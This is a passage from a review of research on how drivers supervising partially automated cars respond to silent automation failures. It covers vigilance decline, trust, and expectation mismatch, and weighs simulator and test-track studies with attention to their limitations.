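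Across 16 experiments, people and machines together did better at routine work when the machine did more (an average correlation of 0.51). But when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, they did worse if the machine had been doing more (−0.34, from nine experiments). People also tended to know less about what was going on when the machine did more (−0.29, from 11 experiments). The correlation with worse performance after a breakdown was much stronger in comparisons of a machine that only supplied information with one that also chose the action (−0.90, from at most six experiments). Few of the original papers reported how large the differences were, so the researchers ranked outcomes by whether the differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore show how consistently a pattern appeared, but give little indication of how many more failures people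 would miss.

For cars, the lumberjack effect concerns the difference between a warning light and a system that steers. Partial automation goes well beyond the point where the machine starts choosing actions, so the meta-analysis gives a reason to worry about it even if the driver has seen it fail. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether a clean record makes the driver worse, because it combined experiments chosen for varying how much the machine did. It also measured failure by how well people performed the task after a breakdown, which is closer to steering out of trouble than to noticing it.

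The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the effect may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had too little statistical power and had not measured the operators' awareness properly. They also thought it gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of more difficulty as the automation did more. A null result from a small study can't rule out the effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from students at desktop computers to experts at work.

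### From the gauges to the road

A driver using partial automation is in a similar position to the people in the flight simulation. The machine controls most of the task, the person is the backup, and the display can look normal while something is going wrong. The driver may also be doing something else, such as talking to a passenger or looking for an exit.

The driver of a Level 2 car is officially required only to watch, much like people in the experiments who had only the gauges to monitor and caught failures well. This comparison suggests that the danger begins when the driver picks up a phone. However, a long motorway drive may be more like the simple watch-keeping task, where people got worse without any distraction. The laboratory results support both predictions, and which is right for a given drive may depend on how much is happening on the road.

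The people in the simulation also had ten seconds to respond to each fault, while a driver may have only two or three. But a driver can feel the car swerve and often see the danger through the windscreen, while a shifted pointer is silent and easy to overlook. The driver also has much more to lose, since a missed fault in the laboratory corrected itself.

Drivers also have opinions about the car before they drive it. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* that earlier research concentrated on the reliability people had experienced, and they examined the effect of the reliability people expect. The experimenters in 1992 had told all participants that the automation would sometimes fail, whereas a new owner may have heard from a salesman that the car practically drives itself.

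Research in cars has not consistently repeated the laboratory findings. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the results of earlier studies as mixed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more, but others did not.

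## Do drivers respond worse after flawless drives?

Drivers probably do respond worse after flawless drives, at least compared with drivers whose car has regularly prompted them to take over. But the most relevant recent evidence comes from only 45 people, and it has several other possible explanations. Most experiments on partial automation last a single session, whereas an owner may use the same car on the same roads for months. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to ownership by having people return for five drives, with the car failing without warning on the last one.

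### Two hours of city driving, then a barrier

Participants sat in a stationary simulator at the Technical University of Munich and made the same 25-minute urban commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The Level 2 system steered, controlled the speed, and responded to traffic lights and pedestrians. Participants could take their hands off the wheel, but a monitoring system warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. Before each drive, the experimenters reminded them to monitor the car. They also asked them to imagine going home after a busy day and to make the trip as comfortable as possible. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach.

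In the first study, which ran from March to May 2024 with 22 people, the car handled everything. In the second, which ran from September to November with 23 people, the car reached five limits in each drive and handed control to the driver. These always included two left turns and a give-way junction, and on some drives they included a postal van the driver had to get around or heavy rain. Four seconds before the system switched off, a sound and a message alerted the driver to take over.

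About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, both groups experienced the same silent failure. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to the sign or the barrier, and its display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, the car was 5.79 seconds from hitting the barrier when it reached the sign. It could have stopped within about 15 metres on a dry road, including a second for the driver to react, so anyone who was paying attention had plenty of time.

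The car made no errors for either group in about two hours, since announced limits are not errors. But one group had also received at least twenty reminders that the car could not do everything.

### How the drivers responded

| | No limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
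| Collided | 2 | 1 |
| Average trust over the five drives (out of 5) | 3.54 | 3.21 |

Drivers of the faultless car reacted significantly later (p = 0.039). Nkusi and colleagues give an effect size of 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen driver of the faultless car had about a 67 per cent chance of reacting later than a randomly chosen driver from the other group. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 51 to 84 per cent, so the true difference could be large or almost nothing.

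The counts in the table also suggest that drivers respond worse after flawless drives, but they are weaker evidence. In the faultless group, 86 per cent of drivers intervened only after the sign, compared with 65 per cent in the other group (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). Nkusi and colleagues report close calls as a share of those late drivers (42 per cent against 27 per cent), which leaves out everyone who avoided a close call by acting early. As a share of all drivers, the figures are 36 and 17 per cent. That gap is wider, but chance could still easily produce it (p = 0.19). Collisions (two against one) were too few to show much about either group.

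Three drivers in the faultless group and eight in the other intervened before they reached the sign. The car had not yet made its error, so they could not have been reacting to it. Presumably they saw the roadworks ahead and took over as a precaution. Part of the difference between the groups was therefore how early drivers anticipated trouble, which is a different skill from spotting an error quickly but at least as useful on a real road.

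### Where they were looking

Drivers in both groups had their eyes off the road about 20 per cent of the time, and this did not change significantly from drive to drive. The warnings may have kept the figure steady. The measure is also crude, because it counts a look at the speedometer the same as a look at a video and does not show how long each glance lasted. Twelve seconds a minute could be twelve one-second glances or three four-second glances, and a car at 30 km/h travels 33 metres in four seconds.

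Nkusi and colleagues also measured how long drivers looked at the instrument panel. Drivers with announced limits looked at it significantly longer (p < 0.001), and in both groups this time fell between the first drive and the last two. Both groups looked away from the road for about the same total time, so the drivers with announced limits presumably spent less of it on other things, such as the tablet. Nkusi and colleagues interpret this as better monitoring, but the takeover messages appeared on that panel, and drivers who expected one every few minutes had a reason to look there. During the silent failure, the panel would have helped only modestly, because it displayed a speed well above the limit on the sign but still showed the automation as active.

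The length of individual glances fits better with the idea that a clean record does harm. In the faultless group, glances away from the road grew longer up to the third and fourth drives, while in the group with announced limits they hardly changed. The researchers plotted these distributions but did not test them statistically. In the fifth drive, before the failure, the faultless group's glances were shorter again and looked much like those in the second drive. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that people expected something unusual in their final session. If so, these drivers were more alert than they had been a few days earlier, and they might have responded worse to a failure in the fourth drive.

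The paper does not report where drivers were looking during the failure. Some drivers who reacted late may have been watching a video, while others may have been looking straight at the barrier and waiting for the car to brake.

### Other differences between the groups

Nkusi and colleagues recruited the groups separately, about six months apart, rather than assigning people to them at random. The groups differed in ways that could matter. About 35 per cent of the group with announced limits drove every day, compared with 14 per cent of the faultless group, and 35 per cent had been in a simulator study before, compared with 64 per cent of the faultless group.

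The groups also differed in trust before the first drive, with the faultless group trusting the car more by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.017). Before the fifth drive, the gap was not much larger, at 0.86 standard deviations. If the announced limits had been holding trust down, the gap should have widened as the drives went on, but it did not widen significantly. Trust before each drive rose over time in both groups. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that system limits "calibrate trust", but most of the difference they found was there from the start. The second group's lower initial trust could also have made them quicker to intervene.

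Practice is another possible explanation. The drivers with announced limits had taken over at least twenty times at four seconds' notice. The others had practised switching the system off during a two-minute introduction, and afterwards did so only by choice. Practice could speed up a driver's hands and feet without making the driver more watchful. The drivers with announced limits had also learned that the car sometimes needed help to get around a postal van in its lane, and a construction barrier in the lane is a similar problem. They may have responded better because they knew about this weakness, rather than because they were more vigilant in general.

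The announced limits could also have made drivers slower, because if a car announces everything it can't do, drivers can find its silence reassuring. Nkusi and colleagues considered this possibility and did not predict which way the result would go. The drivers who had received the warnings did not appear to wait for another one, which is mildly encouraging for designers.

A more serious gap is that nobody met the barrier on their first drive, so the experiment can't show that five flawless drives made anyone respond worse. Two out of 22 newcomers might have hit the barrier on the first day. The results would look much the same if flawless driving did no harm and the reminders helped.

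### Changing the record on purpose

In some experiments, the car made real errors before the critical one. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. The system missed hazards for some drivers, gave false alarms for others, and worked perfectly for the rest. Then it failed in a potentially fatal situation. Drivers were more vigilant and coped better when the system had been less sensitive, and so more likely to miss hazards. They did worse when the car did more of the driving, whatever errors it had made before, which fits the lumberjack effect.

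A 2019 simulator experiment with the same three kinds of braking system gave each driver nine encounters before the system failed to detect a pedestrian. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better at avoiding the pedestrian than drivers who had seen perfect performance or false alarms. The false alarms did not help, probably because a car that brakes for nothing seems overcautious and gives its driver little reason to expect it to overlook a person in the road.

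These experiments come closer than the Munich study to comparing a perfect record with an imperfect one, though they share one of its problems. Drivers who had seen misses did better than drivers who had seen none, but comparing the two groups can't show whether the misses helped or the perfect record hurt.

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), Li, Ye and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to a car whose advice was right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. Each person took 16 rides of about a minute through fog while playing a word game on a screen beside them. As the car approached a junction, it reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested driving on or braking. The person then had seven seconds to press a key to choose.

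| Advice correct | Followed the advice | Trust (out of 5) | Self-rated awareness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| 75% | 76% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.09 | 3.26 |

The people with perfect advice followed every suggestion, but that doesn't show they were complacent, because every suggestion was right. The other groups followed the advice about as often as it was correct and made the right choice at least 95 per cent of the time, so they were evidently checking it and rejecting the bad suggestions. The group with perfect advice never met an error, so nobody knows whether they would have caught one.

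Their lower awareness ratings suggest that they were checking less. One participant in this group said she had virtually stopped observing the environment in the last few rides and just followed the suggestions. This is striking because the experimenters kept telling people that each ride used a different system from a different supplier, so a good record should not have carried over. But the awareness questionnaire also asked how complex and changeable the situation was. A car that is always right makes a junction simpler, so the lower ratings may partly reflect that. The analysis also treated the 480 sets of ratings as independent, although they came from only 30 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

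In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) looked at whether a first impression of an automated car lasts. They randomly assigned 42 students to watch ten videos in which the car handled every situation or ten in which it failed every time. Both groups then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times, depending on the session. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over.

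The students' trust ratings soon adjusted to how well the car was now doing, whichever videos they had seen first. Their choices adjusted more slowly. Those who had started with the flawless videos more often made the choice that matched the outcome, which meant leaving the car alone when it coped or taking over when it failed. This may have been an advantage, but the car succeeded in most of the videos, so somebody who always left it in charge would usually have matched the outcome too. The reported figures combine failures and successes, so they don't show whether the flawless start made people miss more failures.

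Something similar may happen over longer drives. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues at the University of Iowa gave 20 people two half-hour drives at Level 3. In one, the car handled most difficulties itself, and in the other it issued a takeover request for each of them. Half the group had the more capable system first. The order made no significant difference to how drivers' comfort developed, but in *The effect of reliability on drivers’ trust and behavior in conditional automation*, Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown (2019) report that trust formed in the first drive affected behaviour in the second. The car always gave a warning, so the drives did not test whether people miss silent failures.

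Chen and Liu included silent failures in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (2025). Their 60 participants each made six 18-minute drives, with 15 events per drive. In the most reliable condition, the car got one event wrong (93 per cent reliability). Drivers took control an average of 0.65 seconds later when the car missed an obstacle than when it detected the obstacle and gave a warning. The delay was 1.57 seconds (6.09 seconds against 4.52) in the most reliable condition when drivers were also searching for a letter on a tablet.

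That pattern fits the idea that busy drivers are more easily caught off guard when the car has a better record. But some delay is inevitable when there is no alarm, and Chen and Liu did not test a car that was always right. Each driver also drove at all three levels of reliability, so most had probably seen the car miss something before their later drives.

In other recent experiments, drivers already know that the car can fail. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which experimenters told drivers that the car's mistakes might lead to collisions, and the car then headed towards a motorcycle in every automated trial. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), drivers experienced one silent failure during practice and then six more. These designs are sensible for testing displays or driver control, but they remove the car's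 clean record before the measurements begin.

### Different drivers after the same record

Even when everyone has seen the same flawless driving, some people respond much later than others. In a simulator at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 24 people sat through six faultless drives in a car they had been led to believe was fully self-driving. They pressed the brake when they felt the car was going too fast and the accelerator when it seemed too slow. The pedals recorded these opinions but did not control the car. On the seventh drive, the car ran a stop sign.

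Eighteen of the 23 drivers in the analysis pressed the brake before the stop line. The five who pressed it later or not at all had given the car higher trust ratings after the faultless drives (p = 0.017). The error could not have influenced these ratings, because they came before it. But this is a correlation in a very small group, and whatever made these people trust the car might also have made them slow to brake.

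Three-quarters of the drivers caught the error in time despite the clean record. Their task may have helped, because it required them to keep judging the car's speed, and a car that fails to slow for a stop sign is going too fast. Drivers of real Level 2 cars have no such task. Neither this result nor that of the Munich experiment, where most drivers reacted late, is a reliable estimate of how many ordinary drivers would react in time.

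### How long does a clean record have to be?

Opinions and habits can change quickly. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes within ten-minute simulated drives, but cautions that they might take longer in a real car. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the participant who virtually stopped observing did so after little more than 15 minutes of actual driving. In the Munich experiment, average trust across both groups was significantly higher before the drive in the third session than in the first.

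These figures are for trust and attention, and there is much less evidence on how long a clean record must be before drivers miss more errors. Twenty minutes may have been enough in Molloy and Parasuraman's desktop experiment, if tiredness was not the cause. Nine encounters were enough to produce a difference in the 2019 braking experiment, while the Munich drivers had about two hours. These numbers are only how long the experimenters waited, not thresholds, so the effect could have begun earlier or continued to grow.

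Time away from the car may matter too. In the Munich study, average trust rose slightly during most drives and fell back between them, and in the faultless group these drops shrank over the sessions. If that pattern is real, two hours of flawless driving in one afternoon may affect drivers differently from two hours spread over nine to thirteen days.

The two hours also gave the drivers little varied experience, because they made the same commute five times with slightly different traffic. They had never seen the car approach a construction barrier.

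## Can a driver look straight at the hazard and still not act?

Some of the drivers who reacted late in the Munich experiment may have watched the barrier approach and waited for the car to brake. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) filmed drivers in a similar situation on a Swedish test track. After half an hour of supervising a highly reliable car, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit an obstacle in their lane, although almost all of them were looking ahead for the last two seconds. So a driver can look towards a hazard and still fail to act in time. The reason is harder to establish, and researchers have at least three explanations.

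### An obstacle behind the car in front

The 106 participants in the three experiments all worked for Volvo Cars, but not as test drivers or on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic on the track. They had to supervise throughout and could override the automation by steering or braking. After 30 minutes they came to an obstacle in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car. They could see it from a crest about 11 seconds before they reached it. The car in front then hid the obstacle for several seconds before swerving away, which left the driver about 60 metres, or about three seconds, to respond.

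In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but asked them to supervise it anyway and gave them no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. This time the car braked by itself, two seconds before it would have hit the dummy car. Only one driver had begun to steer by then, and five more began afterwards. Nobody knows how many of the others would have acted if the car had not braked.

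In the other two experiments the car did not brake, but the drivers had more help. In one, 16 people read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise. In the other, 60 people were told explicitly in training that the car did not detect objects on the road. The training took place mostly in a classroom, between a day and two weeks earlier. Everyone received a warning after looking away for too long, and half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

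| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |

The differences between these groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. The reminders did seem to make drivers watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. More than a quarter of the drivers with reminders still crashed.

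"Eyes on the object" slightly overstates what the cameras recorded. The researchers coded whether a driver was looking through the windscreen in the direction of travel, which doesn't show that the driver's gaze landed on the bag. Among the 60 trained drivers, six of the 16 who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. That difference is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.008). Nearly everyone was looking ahead again by the last two seconds, but some of the drivers who crashed may have missed the start of the swerve.

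The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. They were driving their employer's car on a closed track with test leaders on board, and they knew they were in a study. Running over a garbage bag can be more sensible than swerving around it, and an inflatable car does little damage. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism makes it impossible to say how often the same thing would happen in traffic. The 28 per cent is still evidence that drivers can fail in this way.

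As in the Munich study, nobody met the obstacle early on, so the experiments can't show that the clean record caused the crashes. The record also wasn't clean for the 16 drivers with the manual, because the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier.

### The last eleven seconds

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each driver's responses: the first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or posture, then hands on the wheel, steering and braking.

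Drivers who crashed generally took each step later, and many never completed the sequence. By impact, about two-thirds had their hands on the wheel, about half had started to steer, and none had braked. Everyone who avoided the obstacle was steering at least a second before reaching it. Only six of these 55 drivers braked, so counting braking alone, as some simulator studies do, would have badly underestimated how many drivers responded.

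Pipkorn and colleagues then compared drivers who said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle with those who said they had not, leaving out four with middling ratings. The times in the table are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 | 7.34 |
| Put hands on wheel, if not already there | 1.23 | 2.40 |
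| Began to steer | 1.10 | 1.91 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

The high-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time as the other group but began to steer 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h the car travels about 16 metres in that time. The delay arose between noticing something and acting on it. If trust had mainly stopped drivers from noticing the obstacle, their surprise should have come later too.

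Among the trained drivers, those who met the dummy car showed surprise two seconds earlier than those who met the smaller garbage bag (8.54 seconds before the obstacle against 6.54). But they did not start steering significantly earlier, and eight of the 30 drivers in each group crashed. The two extra seconds of apparent awareness brought no obvious benefit, although a larger study might have found a small one.

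Visible surprise is only a rough measure of whether a driver noticed the hazard. One person coded the videos, and a driver who sits up or stares may have registered something odd without recognising a bag in the road. About half of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved. Some of their early surprise may have been a reaction to something else, or they may have forgotten that they first saw the obstacle earlier.

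The hands-on-wheel rule made no detectable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with the rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers without it, and those with the rule did not start steering any earlier. The groups were small, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about 15 percentage points in the crash rate to a rise of nearly 30. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the rule had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds beforehand, so a lack of time to reach for it does not explain their crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel could still help if the car suddenly steered the wrong way, because a driver might resist the movement by reflex.

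### Trust ratings made in hindsight

Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. But drivers gave these ratings after they had met the obstacle, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. A driver who had just steered around a garbage bag may have concluded that they hadn't trusted the car much, while one who hit it without acting may have reported high trust to explain why. Crashing could also have lowered drivers' trust, in which case those who crashed had trusted the car even more beforehand than they reported. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association and do not claim that trust caused the crashes.

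Hindsight probably doesn't explain all of it. In the Wisconsin experiment, drivers who braked late or not at all at the stop sign had given the car higher trust ratings before it made the error.

High trust did not always lead to a crash either, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who hit it (p = 0.028), but this is only a hint because Pipkorn and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 to account for multiple comparisons. Trust may have left drivers less time to respond, and those who were surprised later may then have run out of time.

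### Half an hour of looking too little, or too hard

Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns before the obstacle appeared that went with a higher risk of crashing. Some drivers spent little time looking at the road ahead, some kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and some took a long time to look back at the road after an attention reminder.

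The most common pattern was looking too little, which Pipkorn and colleagues report in 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. Many of these drivers had been watching the road poorly for half an hour and happened to be looking ahead when the hazard appeared, so it is harder to describe them as attentive people who made one wrong prediction at the end. A simple attention monitor would rate the concentrated gaze as excellent, but a driver who stares down the middle of the lane may be taking in very little.

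Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three patterns in an algorithm that distinguished very well between drivers who crashed and those who didn't. They propose running it in real time, so that a car could reduce or switch off its assistance when the driver seems disengaged. An algorithm developed on a few dozen people can fit those people's quirks, so it may be less accurate for other drivers and on other roads. The result still suggests that such failures are not purely due to bad luck in the last three seconds.

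### Three explanations

A driver who misses or mishandles a car's first error might have been attending to something else, become worse at watching, or expected the car to handle the situation. All three explanations could apply to the same driver, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen before the error | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Attention drifts to where the driver expects events | The driver looks at, and thinks about, things other than the road | Bringing the driver's eyes back to the road |
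| Vigilance fades with time on task | The driver keeps watching but detects less, even if the car fails often | Shorter periods of monitoring |
| Expectation mismatch | The driver notices the hazard but waits for the car to respond | Making it plain that the driver has to act |

Fading vigilance needs no clean record, whereas attention drift and expectation mismatch can both grow out of one.

### Eyes and thoughts on the scenery

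*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* illustrates attention drift with billboards. Its 27 participants drove one simulated motorway route by hand and another with partial automation, passing ten billboards on each, and then took a surprise memory test on the logos. With the automation on, they looked at the billboards nearly twice as often (23 times on average against 12) and recognised more of them (6.0 against 4.4). They spent 42 per cent of the time looking at the road and mirrors, compared with 65 per cent when driving by hand.

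In the memory test, people recognised about 70 per cent of the billboards they had looked at with automation on, but only about half of those they had looked at in manual driving. So with automation on, they were thinking about the billboards as well as looking at them. They also rated their mental effort as much lower with automation, which may have freed attention for the advertisements.

The experiment included no hazard or automation failure, however, so it can't show that anyone would have missed an error because they were looking at a billboard. It also gives little sign that drivers pay more attention to the scenery the longer the car goes without an error. The number of billboards people looked at fell slightly over the automated drive, from 2.7 of the first three to 2.1 of the last three, when it should have risen if their attention were increasingly drifting. Not having to steer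 may have been enough to produce the effect, although the drive was short and gave the car little time to build a record.

Attention drift explains the long glances in the first Volvo experiment and probably the poor monitoring that Tivesten and colleagues found. But it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, drivers would cope once something brought their eyes back to the road, and 21 people still crashed even though the reminders did bring most drivers' eyes back.

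### Forty minutes of watching for failures

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching had nothing to do with trust, and testing it well in a car requires an automated system that keeps failing. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) ran such a test in a simulator in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. The car steered and held its speed for 40 minutes while drivers watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

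*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary released by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that 22 young adults detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of a drive than at the beginning. Their reactions also slowed, and they found the task difficult and stressful.

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment with 60 drivers, which Rice University announced in 2019. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, so drivers met a dangerous one every 38 or 75 seconds on average. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88 per cent of them. Over the whole drive, the detection rate fell in every group, by 6 to 20 per cent according to their paper or 7 to 21 per cent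 according to the university. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second.

These drivers knew that the car could not detect the hazards, and they met dozens of them. Their detection still got worse as the drive went on, so time on task can harm monitoring even when the car has not seemed flawless. This makes it more likely that tiredness was part of the reason people missed the late failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment.

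Some of the fall in the larger experiment may have occurred because drivers pressed the button less readily as they learned that dangerous vehicles were rarer than in practice. One in ten vehicles had been dangerous during practice, nearly twice the share in the main drive. False alarms also fell, as one would expect if drivers were pressing less readily. But drivers also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones, which the researchers calculated separately from willingness to press.

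The task also differed from ordinary driving in that each vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second, and a driver who missed one suffered no consequence. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared the published experiments and found little overlap between the classic laboratory tasks in which vigilance declines and those researchers use to study vigilance at the wheel. The effect that Greenlee and colleagues found may therefore differ in size on a motorway, where hazards are rarer but last longer and matter more.

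Boredom with the road doesn't seem to fully explain the decline. According to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, a later study by Greenlee and colleagues also gave the hazard task to people driving by hand. The manual drivers' performance did not change over time, while people supervising the automation became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. Something about supervising rather than steering appears to tire people.

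Researchers disagree about why drivers get worse at detecting hazards the longer they watch. Greenlee and colleagues blame overload, meaning that constant watching uses up attention faster than it recovers. In support, they found that drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles came more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. The overload theory also predicts a steeper decline under those conditions, but the differences in that direction were not significant. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, instead emphasise underload, in which a monotonous motorway and a car that does nearly everything leave the driver with too little to think about. Both explanations could be right for different roads, since watching thirty stopped cars a minute is much more work than watching an empty motorway. The dispute affects which remedy would help, because drivers need less to do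 if they are overloaded and more if they are underloaded.

### Waiting for the car to brake

Expectation mismatch could explain why some drivers noticed the obstacle but steered late or not at all. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards in interviews that they had expected the car to act.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) argues, drawing on a theory from neuroscience, that people constantly predict what they will see, hear and feel, and respond to the difference between prediction and reality. Someone driving manually behind another car expects it to stay the same size in the windscreen. If it starts to grow, the driver can accept that the gap is closing or brake to restore it. The growing image prompts braking because the driver did not expect it.

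With automation, the driver may expect the obstacle's image to grow for a moment before the car brakes, in which case the growth neither surprises them nor gives them a reason to act. They have evidence that something is wrong only when the image has grown further than it should have and the car has still not slowed. By then the obstacle may be a second away. On this account, a driver can be awake, attentive and looking in the right place, and still respond late.

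Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others. Some drivers used ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, and others used adaptive cruise control. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control. Neither group had been controlling the speed by foot, so that doesn't easily explain the delay. The main difference was that drivers with adaptive cruise control had reason to think the car would slow down.

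A later experiment at Volvo gives more support. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes drivers who encountered the same swerving car and hidden obstacle after 30 minutes of conditional automation. They received a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle. A comparison group used adaptive cruise control for 30 minutes but steered for themselves. Nobody in any group crashed.

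So the obstacle was avoidable, and half an hour on the track did not by itself make people unable to avoid it. Pipkorn thinks the request made drivers understand that they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. But the request also caught their attention and gave them at least six seconds to prepare before the car in front swerved, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of expectation. The comparison group had no such warning, which makes its clean result more informative. But those drivers had been steering throughout, which may have kept them alert as well as responsible. Pipkorn was also comparing separate experiments, without random assignment between them.

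The simplest version of the explanation does not easily account for the results of the classroom training. The training told drivers that the car would not detect objects on the road, and 16 of the 60 still hit one. Perhaps they had learned the rule but did not apply it after their car had followed the one in front for half an hour. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience with a reliable car may override what people learn about it beforehand. To test this, an experimenter would need trained drivers to meet the obstacle early, before they had gained much of that experience.

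The theory can also be made to fit nearly any result. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the obstacle were still predicting the movement of the car in front, while those who crashed were only following the general situation. This is plausible and fits the poor monitoring before many of the crashes, but nobody measured the drivers' predictions. Victor and colleagues mention another explanation, inattentional blindness, in which people fail to perceive something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They think it less likely, and the signs of surprise support that judgment.

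Drivers can respond late even when they have no reason to expect the car to help. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds that the automation could not detect any hazards. Each person then made two urban drives by hand and two with hands-off automation, with six real or potential hazards in each drive. When driving by hand, most responded before a potential hazard became a real one, but with the automation on they tended to wait until it had. A mistaken belief about the car's abilities is a poor explanation, because the drivers had been told of its limits and had no record of error-free automation to rely on. Having their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals may itself have delayed them. The instructions may also have contributed, because drivers had to keep the automation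 engaged as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to intervene for a pedestrian until the danger was certain.

### From attending to acting

Attention drift mainly affects the first step in catching an error. It can explain why a driver was looking at a billboard or had closed their eyes, and why a reminder helps in those cases. It does little to explain why a driver who has been looking ahead for several seconds and has visibly reacted to the obstacle still fails to act.

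Fading vigilance affects noticing as well as responding. The drivers in Greenlee and colleagues' experiments had no phone or passenger to distract them, and the larger experiment showed that they became worse at telling a dangerous vehicle from a safe one. In the 2018 study, they also pressed the button more slowly. But the drivers didn't have to decide who should deal with the hazard, because the researchers had already decided that for them.

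Expectation mismatch applies to the step of understanding that a human has to act, and time lost there leaves less time to act. About half of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo study began to steer. They had evidently realized that the car would not steer for them, but too late to avoid the crash. None of the three explanations helps much in predicting whether a driver who understands in time will steer well, which depends more on skill and the space available.

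One driver can fail at several of these steps in turn. Most of the drivers who crashed had watched the road too little for half an hour, which looks like drifting attention or fatigue. They were then looking ahead as they approached the obstacle, but they waited instead of acting.

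## How do drivers explain the errors they missed?

In the Danish simulator, 21 of the 43 people who heard a false count of the cars left the automation in charge. According to the reconstructed figures, 14 had missed the error and seven had noticed it. Andersen and colleagues interviewed them afterwards and quote four answers, which explain quite different failures.

### Four answers from the Danish drivers

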